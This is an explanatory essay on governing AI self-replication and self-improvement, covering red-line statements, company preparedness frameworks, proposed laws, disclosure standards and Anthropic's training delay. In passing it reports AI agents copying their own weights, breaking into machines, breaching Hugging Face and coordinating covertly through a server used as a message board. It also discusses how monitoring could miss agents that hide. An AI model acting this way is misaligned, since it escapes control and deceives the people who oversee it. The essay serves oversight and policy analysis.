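In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* after a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included the leading computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Under the statement, no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies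 to trained successors as well as copies.

The words "be able to" make this a limit on ability, and models have arguably crossed it already. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen models copied their own weights to other machines without human help, though researchers had told them to do so. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a red line against *engaging* in unauthorised self-replication, which limits behaviour and so allows models that could copy themselves but don't. The disadvantage is that nobody can be certain a system will cross this line until it does.

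A second IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, dealt with enforcement later in 2024. It called for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Agreeing on the exact lines has proved harder. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes loss of control among seven areas for red lines but notes that its specific proposals did not have participants' full consensus.

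Company frameworks treat the two ways of creating AI systems differently. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* fully tracks AI self-improvement, alongside biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI put autonomous replication in a lower tier of "research categories", which are risks it studies but that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Neither list includes collusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that a company can't safely defend only against dangers it can describe in detail. The replication tests since then strengthen that objection. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI research ability, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the company expects it may soon reach this threshold.

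The law mainly requires companies to document what they do. California and New York require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks or protocols and transparency reports. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to giving the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on their models. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules recognise the risk of loss of control but mostly don't require specific information about handoff. So a company could probably comply without revealing which agents helped train its latest model.

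Bills in the US Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the secretary of homeland security. An order to shut down a company's agents could work while they run on the company's own machines, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere.

### What OpenAI promised after July

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote the *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI further restricted security inside the company because of early evidence of its GPT-6 Astra model's hacking ability.

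OpenAI's technical report sets out more lasting changes. Risky agents must run behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that one failure doesn't expose other systems. The company aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, including during training and tests. It is also writing rules for when to escalate misconduct, and unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers.

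The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if it sets off the most serious kind of alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff correctly worked out that agents were using a server as a message board but let the test continue. Under the new rule, recognising the activity as real would be a reason to stop it. The rule still depends on the monitor rating the alert as severe and on staff acting quickly.

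OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since those agents made little effort to hide, but it is weaker evidence of how well monitoring would work against agents that try to. The plan also partly covers lineages, since OpenAI intends to test internal models that teach other models and to filter AI-written training data that could pass on misaligned behaviour. The plan doesn't mention a channel through which agents could report one another.

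### Disclosing how much companies hand off

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a standard for what companies disclose about handoff. Besides the tests with planted flaws, they propose several measures concerning who controls the creation of successors.

| What a company would disclose | What it could reveal |
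|---|---|
| Time from an agent's action to a flag, a review and a fix | How long a misbehaving agent could keep influencing research |
| Agents' autonomy in each type of task | Whether agents lead an entire line of research |
| Computing capacity that agents can use at their own discretion | How large an experiment they could run without asking |
| Decisions reserved for people | Whether a person must approve large training runs and releases |
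| Share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject | Whether human approval involves independent judgement |
| Cases in which an agent made a reserved decision | Whether the limits hold in practice |

Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones, so even a list of them would be new information. Disclosure would burden companies far less than a pause, and they could report sensitive details to the government in confidence.

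However, somebody independent would have to check the figures, and relying on companies' goodwill has had mixed results. METR's assessment of Anthropic was going to verify how much computing capacity the company devotes to safety, but that check was dropped midway. The proposed measures would also reveal little about which earlier models helped to produce a new one. A company could add a list of the models that helped to train and evaluate each new model.

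### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model, the stage in which it learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment. The company aimed to improve alignment and protect the weights better, which would help against both misaligned successors and theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay.

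*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Another proposal would prevent a chain of models in which each autonomously builds the next. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

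The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects these steps to cause little delay. The median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though this may be slightly too low. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

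The effects are small because research continues with the previous model, which is nearly as good. If a new model would speed up research by 10%, two weeks without it would set research back about 1.3 days. All these forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. They also use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and as a way of slowing AI it is. The wait also gives people time to find faults before a new model helps to build the next. Two weeks would have been just long enough to discover something like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI noticed after eleven days, but far too short for the Anthropic incident that went undetected for about three months. The commitment also covers only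 *capabilities* research, so a new model could apparently start work on alignment or evaluations at once, and a misaligned model could do serious damage there.

### What the rules would cost and whom they could reach

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and research time to rivals. Amodei hopes competition for staff will spread good practice, but he also wants governments to be able to block unsafe models. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes about which models are unsafe, because the science of risk assessment is immature. One advantage of a cap on computing capacity is that an auditor can measure capacity without settling those disputes.

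Amodei and Lifland disagree more sharply about other countries. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead will last. If he is right, even a well-enforced US law would not provide enough time to make AI safe. Records of descent and channels for reporting misconduct are less exposed to this problem, because they protect a company from its own agents whether or not its rivals adopt them.

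Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't require approval for copies, impose a waiting period or withdraw the model. Idowu and colleagues suggest that companies using such models disclose how they have modified and instructed them, which would help with companies that follow the rules. Cloud providers could also check who rents their machines, but the agents that Air and colleagues tested broke into machines instead of renting them. Regulators therefore have the most influence before publication, when a developer can still test whether a model can copy itself and decide to keep the weights private. After publication, containing the model depends largely on the owners of the machines it might spread to.
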